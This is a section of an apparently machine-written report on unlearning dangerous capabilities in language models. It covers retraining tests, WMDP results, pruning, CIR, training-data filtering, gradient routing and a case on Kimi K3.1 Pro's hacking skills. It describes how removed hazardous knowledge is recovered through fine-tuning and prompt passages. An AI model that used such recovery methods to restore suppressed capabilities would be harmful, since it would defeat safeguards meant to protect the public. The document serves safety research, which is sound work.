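The borrowed direction that Li and colleagues tested on their Olmo model shows how easily such a mistake could happen. BLOCK-EM's steering tests help prevent it by screening out features that cannot change the behaviour in either direction. If Enkhbayar's four features had passed such tests, their failure at run time would have been much stronger evidence of redundancy.

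## Retraining tests after a dangerous capability has been removed

The traits in the fine-tuning experiments were mostly dispositions, but developers who worry about biological weapons or cyberattacks also need to remove capabilities. Researchers call removing a capability from a finished model *unlearning*, and they usually do it by training the model further.

Researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to measure how well a dangerous capability has been removed. The answers to its multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves but close to hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. A score near 25% doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model may only have stopped using it, or may do poorly on multiple-choice questions.

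A retraining test is a short run of further training that can reveal knowledge remaining after a deletion. A model can regain a capability by rebuilding it from parts that the deletion left behind, learning it afresh from the new training data, or working out the answers from its general competence. Only rebuilding shows that the deletion missed part of its target, but an attacker can benefit from any of the three.

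### Pruning the neurons for a concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran an early test of this kind. They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and repeated the fine-tuning. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many names a model finds with how many of its answers are right, on a scale from 0 to 1:

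| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After eight epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Pruning half of DistilBERT's neurons removed nearly all of its ability at the task, but retraining it with two passes through about 15,000 sentences restored most of that ability. The ability returned even though the pruning had removed far more than the single unit that a developer might hope to delete. In DistilGPT2, pruning a random half of the neurons did more damage than pruning the half ranked as most relevant to place names, so the ranking had not found the neurons that mattered most for the task.

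Retraining restored the concept in different parts of the network. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT had the largest share of the neurons most responsive to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share fell to 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. Neurons that took up the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues caution that the exact relationship between a neuron's old and new roles is unclear.

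The retraining sentences contained thousands of place names, so the model could have learned the concept from scratch instead of rebuilding it. To test this, researchers could prune the same neurons, reset the remaining weights to random values, and train that network for the same two epochs. If it did much worse than the retrained model, the surviving neurons' earlier learning must have helped.

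### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the retraining data cannot teach the model the answers:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
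4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If a model is retrained on four fifths of the facts and then answers questions about the last fifth correctly, those answers must still have been in its weights. The retraining only undid whatever was keeping the model from giving them.

The test is based on a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model unlearns that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the original training would have produced slightly different weights. After perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which year was correct. If θ stands for the trained weights, *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and *Y* for the correct answer, then

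*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the last fifth as a practical substitute for this quantity. High accuracy means that the mutual information must be high too.

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. The first trained the model away from the facts, the second scrambled its internal activity on them, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They chose settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material, then retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They compared the result with the original model:

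recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's main training, including a set of WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, although guessing inflates the rate somewhat. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

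Stronger unlearning did not remove the targeted facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of the scrambling method until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget.

Facts the model had learned by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birthdays for invented people, then tried to make it forget them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the retrained models must have scored below 35% too. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods removed nearly everything the test could detect. The recovery rate was still high with the third method, scrambling.

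This fits the expectation that recently added traits are the easiest to erase, but the result comes from a single set of isolated facts. A disposition like emergent misalignment draws on personas the model had before fine-tuning, so more remains to rebuild it from. Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on facts from the main training, because a method may look more robust than it is when tested on fine-tuned facts.

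If retraining fails to recover the facts, they may still be in the model. An unlearning method could have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some might not uncover the others. To test a difficult case, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some invented birthdays but still give others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

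The test also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a skill that is hard to divide into independent halves, since practising one half improves the other. For skills, researchers can count the training steps the model needs to relearn them, but the count means little without a baseline. In the striatum experiment on rats, the baseline was the number of trials that untreated animals had needed to master the task.

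### Choosing which weights to edit

Retraining can also show whether an edit changed the stored knowledge or only how the model outputs it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters recall which sport an athlete plays. Layers of neurons first look up the athlete's sport and add this information to the residual stream. Later parts of the model extract it and turn it into an answer.

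Many methods for locating a fact rank the parts of a model by how much each one changes the output. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the later parts. If so, editing those parts could stop the model from giving the usual answer but leave the sport in the stream, and a different question might still draw it out. To find the lookup layers instead, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activity and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply.

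Researchers changed the sports that language models associated with 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only chosen parts of the models, with the same number of weights for each method of choosing. They then retrained the edited models on the original sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the lookup layers relearned the original sports more slowly or not at all, and were less likely to give the original sport in a multiple-choice test. Choosing parts by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the entire model.

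Ablation experiments usually choose a unit because removing it changes the output, but that change doesn't show that the unit stores the knowledge behind the answer. Other units may store it, and the chosen unit may only carry the answer out of the model.

Facts also differ in how easily a model can forget them. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced the connections that a model used to recall details about invented authors. Facts that relied on short paths in the early and middle layers were easier to unlearn than those that relied on longer paths near the output. Across four unlearning methods, the average forgetting score (higher is better) was 61.1 for a set of easy facts and 43.7 for a set of hard ones. A developer who checks a deletion only on easy facts could therefore overestimate how well it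 worked.

### Why unlearned facts come back

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers an explanation for the high recovery rates. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has forgotten the fact, or because it has forgotten what "capital" means or that an answer should follow "is". In a small Llama model, the weight change that unlearned the Paris fact also pushed the model 84% as strongly toward forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

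On this account, removal mostly damages general knowledge that many facts share. Retraining on other facts repairs that knowledge, and the supposedly forgotten fact returns with it. That would explain how a model can recover a hazardous fact by training on different ones.

Sondej and Yang did 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. In each run, they recorded how far accuracy on the hazardous questions had fallen by the time the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining usually reversed only the unlearning that came after that point. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models or methods. Deeb and Roger allowed far more disruption in their experiments, which could explain why their methods removed so little.

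Sondej and Yang developed a method called CIR from this finding. It is meant to leave the shared knowledge intact. It filters out directions common to many texts before each change to the weights, so the change mainly affects what is specific to the hazardous fact. They applied CIR to Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the model for 100 epochs on related facts that were not in the test.

On WMDP's biology questions, CIR reduced accuracy after retraining by 80 times as much as the best competing method. Accuracy can fall by at most about 75 points, from perfect to guessing, so the competing method must have reduced it by less than one point, which makes the absolute scores more informative than the ratio. In one set of tuning runs on the hacking questions, accuracy after retraining was 57.2% with circuit breaking, an earlier method that scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text. Adding CIR's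 filter lowered it to 43.7%, and also changing what the method scrambled lowered it to 37.4%.

Among the methods here that edit a finished model, CIR has the best evidence of removing WMDP knowledge that the model learned in its main training. It still leaves several problems:

- Sondej and Yang used only 144 biology facts and 203 hacking facts, and a real deployment would have to cover many thousands more.
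- The weight change for the Paris fact in English overlapped by only 4% with the change for the same fact in Portuguese. A developer might have to unlearn each fact in several languages.
- The filter assumes that common directions are irrelevant to the target. This is reasonable for a rare fact but not for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which may use directions that appear in many texts.

### An audit with little knowledge to recover

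A retraining test is informative only if the unlearning had a clear effect. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested an unlearning method that protects harmless knowledge in the same field as the dangerous knowledge. The method records the model's activity on harmless questions, finds the main directions of that activity, and prevents the unlearning from affecting them. When the dangerous knowledge is about hacking, this is meant to preserve skills such as checking that a security patch works.

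In the retraining audit, Ronchetti trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B for 100 steps on hacking-related text not used in the unlearning. A version unlearned without the protection regained half of its lost accuracy within 30 steps, while two versions with the protection showed no recovery.

However, the protected versions had hardly lost any accuracy. The original model answered 49.4% of WMDP's 1,987 hacking questions correctly, and the two protected versions answered 48.2% and 48.4%, so the larger loss was only about 24 correct answers. The lack of recovery is therefore weak evidence that the method can resist retraining, and the attack was also short, at 100 steps.

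The method cut the share of hazardous open requests that Qwen answered from 17.9% to 1.5%, but the share rose to 15.8% when a single harmless question and answer came first. The method did not produce refusals in SmolLM3-3B, a model that almost never refused anything. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model toward refusing and does not erase the facts, which this report calls suppressing a capability rather than removing it.

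Granite-4.2-3B lost much of its hacking knowledge, with accuracy falling from 38.4% to 28.1% in one version. But its score on a broad test of academic subjects also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%, so the method had damaged the whole model.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A model that never learned a fact has no remnants of it to rebuild from. For this reason, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe the ideal result of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had been retrained without the unwanted data. They add that complete retraining is generally infeasible for large language models, so researchers rarely have such a model for comparison.

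In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a smaller scale. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents. The strictest filter discarded all of them, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a second model to keep harmless ones in the final training stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

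A model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions. They therefore set aside questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss of ability in other subjects.

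The researchers then retrained the models in two ways. The first used ordinary Wikipedia text with no focus on biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Because the Wikipedia text was not chosen to teach the hazardous facts, the circuit-broken models must have kept most of them rather than learned them again during retraining.

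One test retrained models whose original training data had been filtered, using scientific text on the hazardous subjects that could teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, while earlier methods had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Any improvement in the filtered models was probably new learning, although the filter may have missed some relevant documents.

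Withstanding 10,000 steps of retraining is a large improvement, but it is still only a modest obstacle to an attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, even though they contain only harmless substitutes for dangerous material.

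Filtering also leaves a model's general competence intact. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered hazardous questions about as well as the unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods worked well together. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with passages in the prompt.

Filtering training data seems better suited to removing knowledge than dispositions. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent emergent misalignment, even where it works well against knowledge of pathogens.

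### Separate weights and fresh copies

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text before training, and a model can learn from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to reduce this problem by confining the unwanted knowledge to a chosen block of weights. During training, the developer uses a mask to let text labelled as dangerous change only that block, then deletes the block at the end. Developers hope the block will also store what the model learns from similar unlabelled text, because it already handles the subject.

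If the developer designs a unit to hold the capability, researchers can delete that unit without having to find one afterwards. In principle, this avoids the main difficulty with ablating features in a finished model. The model still needs a retraining test, since some of the knowledge might be stored in other weights, and the method can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

In distillation, a developer trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing model. If the existing model has unlearned a capability well enough that its outputs no longer reveal it, the new network can't learn the capability from them. Unlike the unlearned model, the new network also has no old weights in which the capability could remain. However, distillation requires training another model, and anything that still shows in the outputs can pass to the copy.

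O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept in which Lee and colleagues combined distillation with filtered data and found that the new models were robust to retraining. The result is promising, but those models had at most 500 million parameters, and the retraining lasted no more than 500 steps, a twentieth as long as the retraining of the filtered models.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

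In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training of a much larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material before releasing the open-weight model. It also trained a version without these cuts and gave both a test of exploiting real software flaws:

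| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts made the released model fail about twice as many tasks as the other version, but it kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. Someone who downloaded it would still get a far better hacking tool than its predecessor, even though Moonshot had tried to limit its hacking ability.

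This was a weaker intervention than filtering all of a model's training data. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) writes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks). Anything K3 had learned about hacking was therefore still available to the new model, and K3 could solve a third of the tasks.

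K3 also had the leftover knowledge, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the rise from 33.3% to 81%. The additional training must have taught the model something new or made it better at using what it knew. Most likely, it improved the model's general competence, because exploiting a software flaw requires reading code, working out how it could fail, writing a program and correcting mistakes, all of which ordinary programming tasks teach. The cuts may also have missed some attack material, and the contribution of each factor cannot be determined from these scores.

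The biology experiments are a poor guide to how well filtering would work against hacking. Their questions mostly tested specific facts, which a small model cannot easily deduce. But a model that is good at programming can work out much of what the missing documents contained. To remove its hacking ability completely, a developer might have to remove much of its programming ability as well.

A retraining test could still help explain the 9.5-point gap between the two versions. Researchers could train both on the same small set of exploitation tasks and test them on unrelated software. If the released version caught up almost immediately, it probably needed only a little practice to apply skills it already had. If it still lagged, the cuts had probably withheld knowledge it could not easily infer.
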